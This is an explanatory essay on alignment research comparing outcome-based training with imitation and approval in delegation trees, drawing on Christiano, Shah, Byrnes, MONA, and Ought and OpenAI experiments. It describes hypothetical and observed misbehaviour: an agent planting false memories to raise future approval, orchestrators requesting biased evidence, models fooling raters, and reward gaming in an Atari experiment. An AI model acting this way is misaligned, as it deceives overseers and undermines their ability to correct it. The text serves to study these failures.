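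*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero's internal state as having "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The state serves only to help predict future moves, values and rewards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added a training signal that made MuZero predict its observations too. The model became slightly more accurate, but MuZero's behaviour didn't change qualitatively. A faithful model of the game apparently did little to improve the final score, so training on outcomes does little to encourage one.

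A part can also depend on the parts that trained alongside it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's learned model is less reliable for evaluating ways of playing that were absent from its training. This does less harm within MuZero because the search leans towards moves MuZero already tends to choose, and the model is more accurate for those moves. If someone took the dynamics network out and used it to judge an unfamiliar style of play, the answers would be worse than MuZero's own results suggest.

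MuZero's internal states still retain some meaning, though. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) tried to interpret them and found that the network learned better ones in board games than in Atari games. The network's predictions grew less accurate over longer simulations, but planning corrected many of the errors. This fits Ought's claim, which was only that parts trained this way "need not" capture anything interpretable.

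One step in the iron tree is labelled "Is the risk of bias low?" When training scores this step on its own question, a yes means that the trial was well run. Scoring it on the final answer instead gradually changes a yes to mean that including the trial helps that answer pass. The two meanings agree for most trials but differ for a sloppy trial that supports the expected conclusion. A person who reads the finished tree will see "low risk of bias" beside that trial, with no sign that the meaning has changed.

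Errors in different steps can also cancel out. For example, the search step might return too many favourable trials while the synthesis step has learned to discount favourable trials, so the final answers look fine. If a developer then replaced the search step with a more balanced one, the synthesis step would start discounting good evidence. Supervising each step separately would have caught both faults, which were not visible in the final score.

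Imitation loses some labels too, because distillation discards the tree. But the team that produces the training answers still works in labelled steps, which people can check before the model learns from the answers, whereas outcome training changes the steps themselves.

### A memory that learns to plan

Christiano made the argument about credit in Arbital's *Optimization and goals*, an essay from his blog on AI control. He imagines an approval-directed agent with two learned functions. One, *A*, chooses an action from the current memory state, and the other, *S*, updates the memory after each observation:

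*a*ₜ = *A*(*s*ₜ)  and  *s*ₜ₊₁ = *S*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ).

Here *x*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action it takes, and *s*ₜ is a list of numbers that starts at zero. To collect data, people let the current version control a robot, and at every step they record how much they would approve of each possible action in a table, *r*ₜ. Training then adjusts *A* and *S* to maximise total approval, Σ *r*ₜ(*a*ₜ).

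This looks safely short-sighted. Each reward concerns one action, and *A* is just a classifier that labels a memory state with the most approved action, so it cannot contain a long-term plan.

The planning happens in *S*. The memory can't hold everything, and a stored fact helps only when a later action needs it. For example, it might have room for only one of two facts. Fact X would add 1 point of approval at the next step and nothing afterwards, while fact Y would add nothing at the next step and 1 point at each of the three steps after that. Maximising total approval means storing Y. This is desirable, because a memory that served only the next step would drop everything not needed immediately.

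To choose well, *S* has to predict which situations will come up, what the agent will observe in them, and how *A* will respond to different memories. It might skip a fact because someone will repeat it. It might work on a puzzle over many steps and store the answer for later. With enough data and a large enough space of functions, Christiano expects rough habits like these to converge on rationally choosing whichever memory brings the most future reward.

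During training, this foresight can't affect the world, because the recorded actions came from earlier versions of the agent and a different memory wouldn't have changed them. After deployment, a different memory leads to a different action, and a good general learner will notice. It may find that when it forgets where an item is, people tend to remind it. It may then store a false memory that the user asked it to write down X. *A* writes X down. Approval is low for a few steps, since the user asked for no such thing, but the note helps with many later actions and total approval ends up higher. In Christiano's most extreme case, which he calls facetious, the agent "remembers" an instruction to build another AI that will maximise its future reward.

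Each reward in this story was approval of a single action, but the trouble came from adding the rewards up and letting the total shape the memory. Approval therefore protects against this only if training also limits what gets credit for each reward. A weak *S* wouldn't show goals and a very powerful one might, but Christiano couldn't say whether goal-directed behaviour would appear before or after human-level performance. He was wary of any design that works only while the system is good enough but not too good.

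In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested part of this mechanism. A language model also computes internal states at each position in a text and uses them at later positions. Ordinary training lets errors at later positions adjust the earlier computation. The model could therefore learn to compute things it doesn't need yet, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help now might happen to help later too, which they call breadcrumbs. To separate the two, they trained some models so that errors at later positions could not adjust the computation at earlier ones.

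They first built a task that rewards preparation. The model reads random numbers and must occasionally output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. Computing each sine as its number arrives makes the later sum easy but doesn't help with the current output. In one version, the sum came up at only 1% of positions, so a given sine had a 90% chance of never being needed. Ordinary training still taught the model to compute the sines in advance. Its normalised error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the model without backward credit and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

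On ordinary text the effect was small. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 without backward credit, while a model that couldn't use earlier positions at all reached 5.33. Most of what the model carried forward was breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more as models grew, but the largest model Wu and colleagues tried had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiments support the first half of Christiano's argument, that credit from later steps produces preparation in earlier ones. They don't test the second half, because the models only predicted fixed texts and couldn't influence anything in the world.

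### Delegation messages in the place of memory

An orchestrator has a version of *s*. It writes a message to a subagent, which sends back a report that later steps use. These messages largely determine what information the rest of the tree has. Training on outcome reward makes similar messages more likely if the final answer scored well, so the orchestrator learns to pick messages for their later effects, much as *S* picks memories.

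This is more worrying than the original case because an orchestrator's messages change what its subagents do during training. Christiano's network trained on recorded actions that its memory couldn't change, so it would have had to learn after deployment that its memory affected events. If an orchestrator's score rises when it asks for "trials that agree with the usual recommendation", training can reinforce that request directly.

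It also helps that a delegation message is usually a sentence, while the network's memory is a list of numbers. One response Christiano considers in the Arbital essay is to approve the memory updates as well as the actions, but he worried that engineers would then have to decide how the system should store its knowledge. This is much more manageable with messages in plain language, since an overseer can read the request for agreeable trials and give it a low score.

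Even if the overseer rates every message, training on the sum of the ratings can favour a message the overseer disliked. Suppose the overseer rates a biased request at 0.2 and an honest one at 0.9. The biased request brings in tidy, consistent reports, so the next three steps look good and earn 0.95 each. The honest request brings in conflicting trials, and the next three steps earn 0.7 each. The totals are 0.2 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.05 for the biased request and 0.9 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.0 for the honest one, so training on the total favours the biased request. If each message gets credit only for its own rating, training favours the honest request by 0.9 to 0.2.

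The remedy is to stop credit at the boundary between steps. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes describes the rule as never passing a training signal back through a period in which the system acts on the world and the consequences play out. When training updates the model on one step, it treats everything before that step as given. Byrnes stresses how odd the resulting outlook would be, comparing it to that of an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before they press "send" and that their boss will then judge the email on how good an idea sending it seems. The employee believes this again when writing the next email, even though the world didn't end.

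Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has this incentive for the current state and reward and for all later ones. If training credits each action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, the agent has this incentive only for the current step. That step includes the approval, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer.

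Christiano had considered a similar cut for his recurrent network, letting credit flow back only one step. He thought it optimistic to hope that a memory trained to be useful one step later would also be useful over longer periods. A delegation tree partly avoids this difficulty, because the overseer can rate a message by how useful it expects the message to be much later. But the overseer is then thinking about the long run, which critics of myopic training saw as a problem.

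### Does far-sighted approval restore the same incentives?

Alignment researchers debated this in 2020. The objection was that if overseers approve of actions because of their long-run effects, an agent earns approval by working out which actions have the best long-run effects, and this takes the same planning that outcome reward would have taught it. To train an agent that builds rockets, for instance, the overseer must approve of particular nuts and bolts months before anyone needs them. An overseer who can do that is already judging expected outcomes, and could just wait and judge the real ones.

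The objection has a mathematical form. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the overseer's approval of action *a* in situation *s*, let *s*′ be the situation that follows, and let γ be a discount on later rewards. Then define a reward

*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ maxₐ′ *M*(*s*′, *a*′).

A long-term planner that maximises *R* behaves just like a myopic agent that maximises *M*. For example, if the overseer rates plan H at 0.9 and plan G at 0.2, the best rating available at the next step is 0.8 either way, and γ = 0.9, then the discounted next rating is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rewards are 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18 for H and 0.2 − 0.72 = −0.52 for G. The planner adds back the 0.72 it expects later and values the plans at 0.9 and 0.2, just as the overseer did. Every approval signal has an equivalent ordinary reward of this kind, so the critics saw nothing inherently safe about approval.

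Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, accepted the mathematics and agreed that myopic training needn't produce a model that thinks myopically. But he defended approval by arguing that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic policy the best one available, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal. A small error in approval is unlikely to do that, since the overseer would also have to approve of the catastrophic steps.

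One of his examples was a boat in a racing game that learned to circle because the automatic reward favoured it. A person rating the boat's moves wouldn't have approved. The critics' example was an agent that gathers berries. They argued that it learns to do whatever yields berries, whether it gets a point per berry or approval for actions that should lead to more berries. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop.

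This also explains why the mathematical equivalence between *M* and *R* matters less than it seems to. The formula for *R* starts from *M*, so developers have to know what the overseer would approve of before they can write the matching reward. If they write a reward from scratch, such as a point per berry, they get a different function with different errors. If they do have *M*, converting it into *R* only makes the agent redo credit assignment that the overseer has already done.

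The critics answered that a watchful overseer can punish a power grab through rewards too, and that forecasting can expose the overseer to manipulation. In their example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest, reads the predicted propaganda, is swayed by it, and rates the first paragraph a little higher. Shah thought that people are better at approving actions than at setting rewards, and that much of their judgement doesn't depend on forecasts. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five with the organs, and they do so without comparing outcomes.

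Shah and his main critic agreed that their central disagreement was over whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Both were mainly considering an overseer more capable than the agent, which amplification is supposed to provide, and the critic thought the answer would depend on what actually happens during amplification. Shah conceded that if the agent is more capable than the overseer, myopic training probably isn't much better than ordinary reinforcement learning. His defence therefore also requires a team of copies to remain more capable than the model it trains.

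Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that depends on observing what an action led to. An overseer who waits until the task is over can be misled by a series of actions into thinking the result is splendid. The overseer would then give every action in the series a high rating, even when rating each one separately, just as outcome reward would. Under their rule, the overseer may approve of excluding a trial because it will probably distort the review, but may not wait to see how the review scores.

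The dispute largely doesn't apply to imitation, because training compares the model's output with what the overseer did, without estimating the consequences of the model's actions. *Open Problems in Myopia* adds that a myopic imitator would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier. An imperfect imitation could still be unsafe.

Byrnes raises a problem that remains even with an excellent overseer. He grants that stopping credit between steps keeps training from reinforcing real-world power-seeking. But the overseer's ratings depend partly on what the overseer expects to happen, so a model that forecasts consequences well will predict the ratings better, and it may come to care about the consequences themselves. Training will strengthen that concern as long as it also helps the model score well at the next step. Caring about consequences and scoring well might conflict only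 in some unfamiliar situation, when it is too late to correct the model. Shah's defence doesn't cover this case, because it is about which actions training rewards, and two models can earn the same rewards for different reasons.

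## Did the proposals rule out reinforcement learning, or only some rewards?

People often, and understandably, describe iterated amplification as a way to train AI without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of the method described specifying goals by showing how to split up a task, "rather than by providing labeled data or a reward function". The 2018 experiments used only supervised learning, and William_S began his post on the subject by admitting that he usually pictured the imitation version too.

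The same post noted that Christiano had also discussed using reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise the team's approval. In the comments, Rohin Shah wasn't sure what using RL here would mean, and Christiano replied, "I usually mention RL as the intended distillation procedure when I describe the scheme". His series of posts, *Iterated Amplification*, also refers readers to the post *Benign model-free RL* for the general outline of the method. He accepted training a model to maximise a reward, as long as the reward came from the overseer's judgement.

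### One rating, many words

Shah had also asked why the method needed reinforcement learning, which is mostly useful when a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. An approval rating arrives immediately, so he didn't see what the algorithm would add. Christiano answered that a language model still has to write its answer one word at a time. As Shah understood it, the model's situation is the question plus the words so far, and its action is to add another word. Every word gets a reward of zero except the one that ends the answer, which gets the overseer's reply to "How good is this answer?"

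Suppose a helper in the iron tree writes a 200-word summary of a trial and the overseer rates it 0.9. Training uses that rating to assign credit to all 200 words. Another copy later writes the final recommendation, which the overseer rates separately, and that rating doesn't affect the credit given to the summary.

The difference between approval and outcome reward then depends largely on how much work designers count as one answer. If they counted a year-long research project as one answer, a single rating at the end would credit every step, which would again be outcome reward, with a person as the grader.

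Imitation can also use reinforcement learning. One common method trains a second network to tell the model's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the model whenever the second network guesses wrong. The model is still learning to copy, but by maximising a reward.

### Copying the team's answer or maximising its rating

Take a question *q*. In imitative amplification, the team of H and the copies produces an answer *a*\*, and training shifts the model's parameters in the direction

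∇ log *p*(*a*\* | *q*),

which makes the team's answer more likely. Approval-based amplification uses the REINFORCE update given earlier, with the team's rating *r*(*a*) of the model's own answer *a* as the score:

*r*(*a*) × ∇ log *p*(*a* | *q*).

These rules can produce different answers. Suppose that when asked about iron tablets, the team answers "take them" 70% of the time, "get a blood test first" 25% of the time and "don't bother" 5% of the time. Shown all three answers, it would rate them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. A good imitator learns to give the three answers in the same proportions as the team, while a model trained on approval learns to recommend the blood test every time, because the team is more reliable at recognising the best answer than at thinking of it.

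William_S nevertheless claimed that, with unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both versions converge on the answer the team would rate highest. This is true only of his unusual kind of imitation, in which the person being imitated can try one candidate answer after another, have the team rate each, and keep the best, which the model then learns to give. Shah and Wei Dai, another regular contributor to these debates, objected that this isn't really imitation. Shah pointed out that any reward function could replace the rating, which would make the procedure an ordinary reinforcement learning method based on random search. William_S replied that an imitated person can search this way by default, and that banning such searches might make the system much less capable.

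With limited computation, the choice of rule matters more. William_S expected imitation to produce fewer surprises and to learn faster from good demonstrations, since the model doesn't have to find a good answer by chance first. He expected approval to be faster if the demonstrations were poor or hard to reproduce exactly. Hubinger adds that approval may carry more information, because judging work is usually easier than doing it. Approval also allows ideas that no person would have had, including bad ideas that sound convincing. If those ideas take years to fail, approval will seem to work better than it does.

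Hubinger also compares what the two versions would become if training were perfect. Imitation approaches HCH, the idealised tree made up only of people. Approval approaches a tree in which people alternate with models, each trained for the approval of a person who is consulting an older model. It is much harder to guarantee anything about this second tree, because someone would have to predict how all its models behave. Hubinger notes that approval training could still lead to HCH if H decided on an answer before seeing the model's, then rated the model by how close it came.

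A system can also combine imitation with maximising a rating. In William_S's video game example, the model learns to answer "What is a good action here?" by maximising the team's rating of the action. It learns to produce those ratings by imitating a reasoner who first asks for the most useful information about the action's consequences, and it learns to choose that information by maximising a rating of its usefulness. Such a system could learn to split problems better than people do, but William_S warned that it could also drift far from what its human demonstrators would have done.

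### The robot that copies only the failures

Christiano wanted approval mainly because imitation goes wrong when the model is weaker than the team it copies. *Against mimicry*, an Arbital page from his AI control blog, explains this with a robot learning to stack blocks. The person it copies succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock over a pile much as the person does.

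The robot can never match the person's quick successes, so failure is the only behaviour they share. If the robot fails with probability *f*, the chance that one of its trials looks like one of the person's is 0.05*f*, which is highest when the robot drops the blocks every time. Always failing also minimises the KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's, a standard measure of mismatch. The divergence is log 20, or about 3.0, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever does something the person never does, such as building a slow tower.

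People would prefer the slow tower, which the person never demonstrated. A less strict imitator might not do better, since it would probably try to build the quick tower and fail.

In the iron tree, a team of thirty copies might read thirty trials and combine the results exactly, which a single model can't do in one step. Suppose the team writes "the evidence is unclear" in 5% of cases. A model that imitates the team strictly would write that sentence every time, because it can reproduce the sentence but not the team's synthesis. A model that imitates less strictly might write a confident synthesis in the team's style, with the wrong numbers. Someone who wants advice would prefer a rough synthesis that the model can manage to either of these.

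This is a bigger problem for amplification than for ordinary imitation, because the team gets stronger every round and will eventually exceed what the model can represent. It also weakens the safety case for imitation. Cohen and Hutter argue from what a good imitator of humans would do, but a model that can't match its team can only approximate it, and some approximations produce behavior that no human would.

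One fix for imitation is for H to work in a way the model can copy, but H would then have to understand the model's limits, which may be harder than doing the task. Christiano proposed another, "meeting halfway", in which a network trained to tell H's behavior from the model's helps H behave more like the model. A commenter suggested measuring distance differently, so that a tower built slowly counts as close to one built quickly. This seems fine for blocks, but there is no obvious distance between two pieces of medical advice, and inventing one means deciding which differences matter, which is already a kind of rating.

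Christiano concluded that it was sensible to fall back on maximisation, which he called "the only one which we really understand at the moment". The model could maximise a rater's score for its actions, or a goal inferred from the person's behaviour. He still wanted to fix direct imitation if possible, because maximisation has problems too.

### What the overseer can't see

In the earlier example of the copied painting, the painter needs only one picture to copy, while the rater would have to compare the result with every existing picture. An agent has a similar advantage whenever it chooses an action, because the computation behind its choice is evidence of how good the action is, and the overseer may not have access to that computation.

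Showing the overseer which paintings the agent looked at helps, unless the agent memorised one during training. The agent could also learn to explain its choices, but its aims would then conflict, since an honest explanation will sometimes lower its rating. Imitation has the same problem, because a network that has to tell the model's pictures from a person's can't be given access to the model's internals without revealing which pictures are the model's.

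The overseer could reject any action it doesn't understand. Christiano thought an AI trained this way would lose out to less restricted ones, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to find. An overseer might instead approve of an action because similar actions turned out well in the past. Christiano considered this kind of reasoning too important to leave out, but it lets past outcomes influence the ratings. Suppose a network's owner has a faulty attack detector, and one security measure happens to stop it from detecting attacks. An overseer who learns from the detector's record will approve of more measures like that one.

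### Training against a rater's mistakes

In the earlier numerical example, approval would favour the shortcut, plan G, if the overseer rated it 0.95, above the 0.9 for honest checking. The model could earn that rating by describing plan G as "comparing the synthesis with expert consensus", because the overseer can't see that the model chose its answer first.

Dai objected that any rater that has a flaw will eventually be fooled if training goes on for long enough. The model will get a high rating for the answer that fools the rater and become more likely to produce it again. Even if only one answer in a million fools the rater, a run of 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including one, a run of a million has a 63% chance, and a run of ten million is almost certain to include one.

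William_S agreed, but thought imitation had the same problem, because the people being imitated may search for highly rated answers themselves. The iron example illustrates this. The table starts from even odds and uses the overseer's mistaken rating, average updates, and a step size of 1.

| What the model learns from | Final probability of plan G | Steps to go from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Close to 100% | About 270 |
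| Imitating people who choose G 5% of the time | 5% | Never gets there |
| Imitating a team that always picks its top-rated plan | Close to 100% | About 10 |

Imitation protects the model only if the team doesn't search hard for the highest rating. If it does, the model learns the team's mistake much faster from imitation than from approval, because every demonstration now shows plan G.

William_S described two possible solutions, though he admitted that nobody had yet made either work. One was to make the rater reject any answer it wasn't sure about, even if that meant losing some good ones. The other was to give the rater more computation as training went on. Suppose extra checking cuts the chance that the *n*th answer fools the rater to one in a million divided by *n*². The chance that any answer fools it over an endless run is then less than two in a million, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …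 adds up to about 1.64. This works only if the rater can detect every misleading answer given enough computation, and flaws in what the overseer knows or values might remain no matter how much computation is used.

Dai suggested that training could stop short of full maximisation, for example by choosing at random from the better answers. Christiano thought it might help to keep the model close to an attempted imitation, but that the rater would still have to be made secure. He reasoned that a competitive system has to search for highly rated actions when it is in use, and that people in the team also search for good answers. Dai replied that a search run by the overseer is safer, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to test and which kinds to avoid, while a training algorithm searches blindly within limits set in advance.

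Dai also pointed out that the model may not intend to fool anyone. Training could reward a harmless-looking line of thought that triggers a flaw in the rater, and an overseer who searched the model's reasoning for a plan to deceive wouldn't find one. In an interview about *MONA* on the podcast AXRP (2025), Daniel Filan described the usual distinction between outer misalignment, which is bad behaviour that training rewarded, and inner misalignment, which is bad behaviour that comes from the model's own leanings and was never rewarded. Dai's worry is about outer misalignment, so it applies even to a model with no hidden aims.

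Hubinger expected training to change models gradually enough that a team could use an earlier model to inspect each new one and go back to the last acceptable version if something went wrong. But he was more sceptical than Christiano about moving away from supervised imitation. In his overview, he warned that training on approval directly encourages the model to fool the human, H, which could make it hide facts or obscure its own workings during an inspection.

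The same overview describes a compromise that uses outcome reward inside the tree. The model imitates the team but also earns a reward when H does well in some environment using the model's answers. The ideal result is still HCH if training gradually shifts all the weight to imitation, but if the weight shifts to the reward, the result is whatever behaviour earns the most reward in that environment. Training could also maximise the reward while keeping the model within a fixed distance of HCH. Hubinger thought the reward might teach the model to present information clearly to people, or to trick them.

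### Should an agent aim for a good grade?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued against building agents whose goal is a high grade. He contrasted an agent that tries to make diamonds with one that tries to propose plans that a grader will rate highly for making diamonds. The second agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, because it gains from any plan the grader overrates. This design sets the agent against the grader, even though both are parts of the same system.

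Turner left open whether developers should use graders in training. People can teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by rating its attempts, and the robot may learn to do backflips without learning to seek high ratings. His argument does apply to Arthur, Christiano's approval-directed agent, who chooses whatever he expects Hugh to rate highest.

Shah replied that both designs require trainers to judge an agent's plans accurately. Trainers who try to give an agent the right values but misjudge its plans will reward plans that serve some other value. If they can judge plans accurately enough to avoid this, they already have a grader that the agent can't fool. If they can't, an agent designed to satisfy the grader will manipulate it, and an agent meant to have the right values will compete with people for resources to spend on the wrong goal. Shah challenged his opponents to describe a failure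 of the grader-based design that has no counterpart in the other.

A defender of Turner's view answered that an agent that values diamonds will use its intelligence to avoid being fooled about them, but an agent that values grades won't, so its designers need a grader that can withstand any trick the agent thinks of. Shah admitted that his argument was loose. Training good values might require a grader that is 80% of the way to perfect, while an agent that aims for grades might need one that is more than 99% of the way. If the gap is that large, developers who train on approval have good reason to hope that the model doesn't learn to want approval.

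### Judging results with help

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method in which people do judge outcomes. A user gives feedback on results, a reward model learns to predict the feedback, and an agent learns to maximise the predictions. In recursive reward modeling, agents trained this way on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, the helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, and the user then judges the book.

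Leike and colleagues chose to reward outcomes because they assumed that evaluating results is often easier than producing good behaviour. A user who demonstrates a task, or rates every move, needs to know roughly how to do it well, and the agent probably won't get much better than the user. With feedback on results, the agent has to work out which actions led to success. They still called their method an instance of iterated amplification, and Christiano agreed that it fits the framework.

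Recursive reward modeling, however, does not limit credit to single steps. Hubinger notes that it can teach long-term strategies that approval of single steps would not. He also warns that if each model in the tree has goals for the final output, the models might compete for control of it. Leike and colleagues suggested that feedback on how to split up an evaluation could come from real-world results, which is close to training an orchestrator on outcomes.

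Their paper also describes an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed. Ongoing feedback lets people close a loophole after an agent finds it, but only if they notice it. Leike and colleagues called reward gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

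Ought also moved towards judging finished work when it shifted its focus from factored cognition to factored evaluation, in which a model proposes a complete answer and people split up the judging. For the iron question, a model might recommend a blood test and cite six trials. One helper would check that a trial exists, another that its results match the citation, and a third whether the participants resemble the person asking. Imitation suits factored cognition because the team produces an answer for a model to copy. Factored evaluation instead produces a rating for the model to maximise. William_S said that factored evaluation made experiments with people easier to run, but he still leaned towards imitation wherever it was feasible.

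### What the original design forbids

The four ways of training a delegation tree differ in where the signal comes from and how far the credit for it travels.

| Training method | Source of the signal | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | The team's own answer or step | The model's copy of it |
| Approval-based amplification | The team's rating of an answer or step | Only the work the team rated |
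| Recursive reward modeling | A person's judgement of the result, with help from earlier agents | Every action that led to the result |
| Outcome reward from an automatic check | A score computed from the final result | Every step in the tree |

Christiano's design allows reinforcement learning, learned reward models and ratings based on what the overseer expects to happen. The overseer may look at an action's short-term effects before rating it. A program may also mark small tasks that it can measure correctly, such as a helper copying the number of participants from a trial.

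It forbids two things. Developers may not replace the overseer's judgement of a piece of work with a score computed from how the whole task turned out, and they may not credit that work with scores that later work earns. If *J* is the overseer's judgement and *wₜ* is the piece of work done at step *t*, then the reward for that work has to be

*Rₜ* = *J*(*wₜ*),

with no term for the final result and none for *Rₜ*₊₁ or anything after it.

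## Why did developers train on outcomes anyway?

A developer who follows that rule can't train the steps on the final score, which is often the easiest thing to measure. The rule is worth following only if a tree trained on imitation or approval can do roughly the same work as a system trained on results, a condition alignment researchers call competitiveness. In the discussion under *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), one commenter split the case for iterated amplification into two questions: whether a weak, aligned system stays aligned as it is scaled up, and whether the result can compete with systems built in other ways. If it can't, the commenter wrote, developers will have strong incentives to build something else, which may not be aligned.

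The training loop can make progress if ten copies do only slightly better than one, but to be competitive, the tree has to come close to the best rival. Suppose an outcome-trained model answers the iron question well 80% of the time for a dollar. A hospital might pay two dollars for a tree that answers it well 75% of the time and shows its steps, but probably not a hundred dollars for one that succeeds 50% of the time.

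### Ten minutes per person

Before anyone relied on models to do hard thinking in small pieces, Ought wanted to learn whether people could do it. In its relay experiment, from September to November 2018, volunteers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. Each volunteer had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

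Between them, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range a lone player would have needed. The comparison is rough because some problems got many more turns than others and only 25 had chains of more than five people. Most players also had little practice. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on problems like these.

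The longest chain had 41 players. They made good progress, but one line of the program still had a bug at the end, because ten minutes was too short to find it in code that long. One participant remembered opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that could be done without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But on one puzzle, about prize strings, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the right answer.

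The relay differed from a delegation tree, though, because each player inherited the whole problem and everyone's notes on it, while a helper in a tree sees only its own subquestion.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiment did use trees. Evans (2020) wrote in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that its purpose was to learn whether iterated amplification and related approaches are viable. In the design Ought (2020) describes, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

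Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and the quotations for and against it. None of them read the review. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its tree looked sound. They collected 2,722 judgements on 49 complete trees.

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
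|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Evidence clearly helped, but these figures present the method favourably. Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, separately for each row, and other reasonable rules cut the accuracy of the deepest trees to 59% or 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The results also don't establish that adding subclaims worked better than using quotations alone. That comparison matters most because the method relies on ever deeper trees.

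The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered, and no short quotation was enough to correct the impression. Judges also tended not to notice when an argument lacked evidence it needed. Someone who sees one step at a time can check the evidence presented much more easily than they can notice that something is missing.

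### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI tried recursive supervision with a trained model in 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues taught GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Christiano was one of the team's two managers.

A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages, so the model never had to decide how to split the task. The model summarised each passage, then joined the summaries of about ten passages at a time and summarised those, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, it also saw summaries from earlier in the book for context.

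Human labellers first wrote summaries for GPT-3 to imitate. Later they compared pairs of its summaries, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to score well on the reward model. Each summary counted as a separate episode, and no reward passed from one node of the tree to another, as Christiano's design requires. This also saved money, because labellers could judge a high-level summary from the summaries below it, whereas reading the whole book for each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much.

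According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books*, people who had read the books rated the model's summaries on a seven-point scale. They gave 5% of the summaries a six, about the average for summaries written by people, and 15% a five. Wu and colleagues found that the summaries contained important events but often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best summary from the version trained only by imitation had two sentences about a woman named Laura who had breast cancer, which may have been the main point of one passage but wasn't a main point of the book.

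In the discussion under *Summarizing Books with Human Feedback (recursive GPT-3)*, a member of the project expected the method to produce worse summaries than training a model end to end on whole books. A good summary needs questions that the fixed way of splitting the book didn't allow. For example, if a character in chapter two doesn't appear in the summary of chapter one, someone has to ask a reader of chapter one who that is. The commenter wrote that without better ways to split tasks, developers who go beyond what people can oversee directly will be forced to use whatever proxy is available for the final result. They will judge a plan by whether it earned a high reward when it was run, because it will be too complex for anyone to evaluate beforehand.

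The people in Ought's experiments and GPT-3 both worked under tight limits. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so no one has to split a book to fit a model's limits. But the overseer still can't read a thousand books, and that was always the more important reason for splitting the task.

### Why Wentworth expected splitting to fail

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought these difficulties were predictable. In August 2022 he published a deliberately one-sided attack on what he called problem factorization, adding that his considered views were kinder. He saw the idealised tree of people consulting people as an infinite bureaucracy. Defenders of the approach said that real bureaucracies fail because of office politics, which copies of one helpful person wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help. In his view, their organisations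 fail because coordination and clear boundaries between jobs are scarce.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law. Together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law, because neither can tell which parts of their own knowledge the other needs. In another, a product designer who can't code has the same problem working with an engineer. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but Wentworth saw no good general solution.

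A commenter who had worked in many engineering teams wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge of the whole project. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, and a helper who is told only about the laser can't suggest that. The commenter expected the project to collapse if a hundred people each had a tenth of the time.

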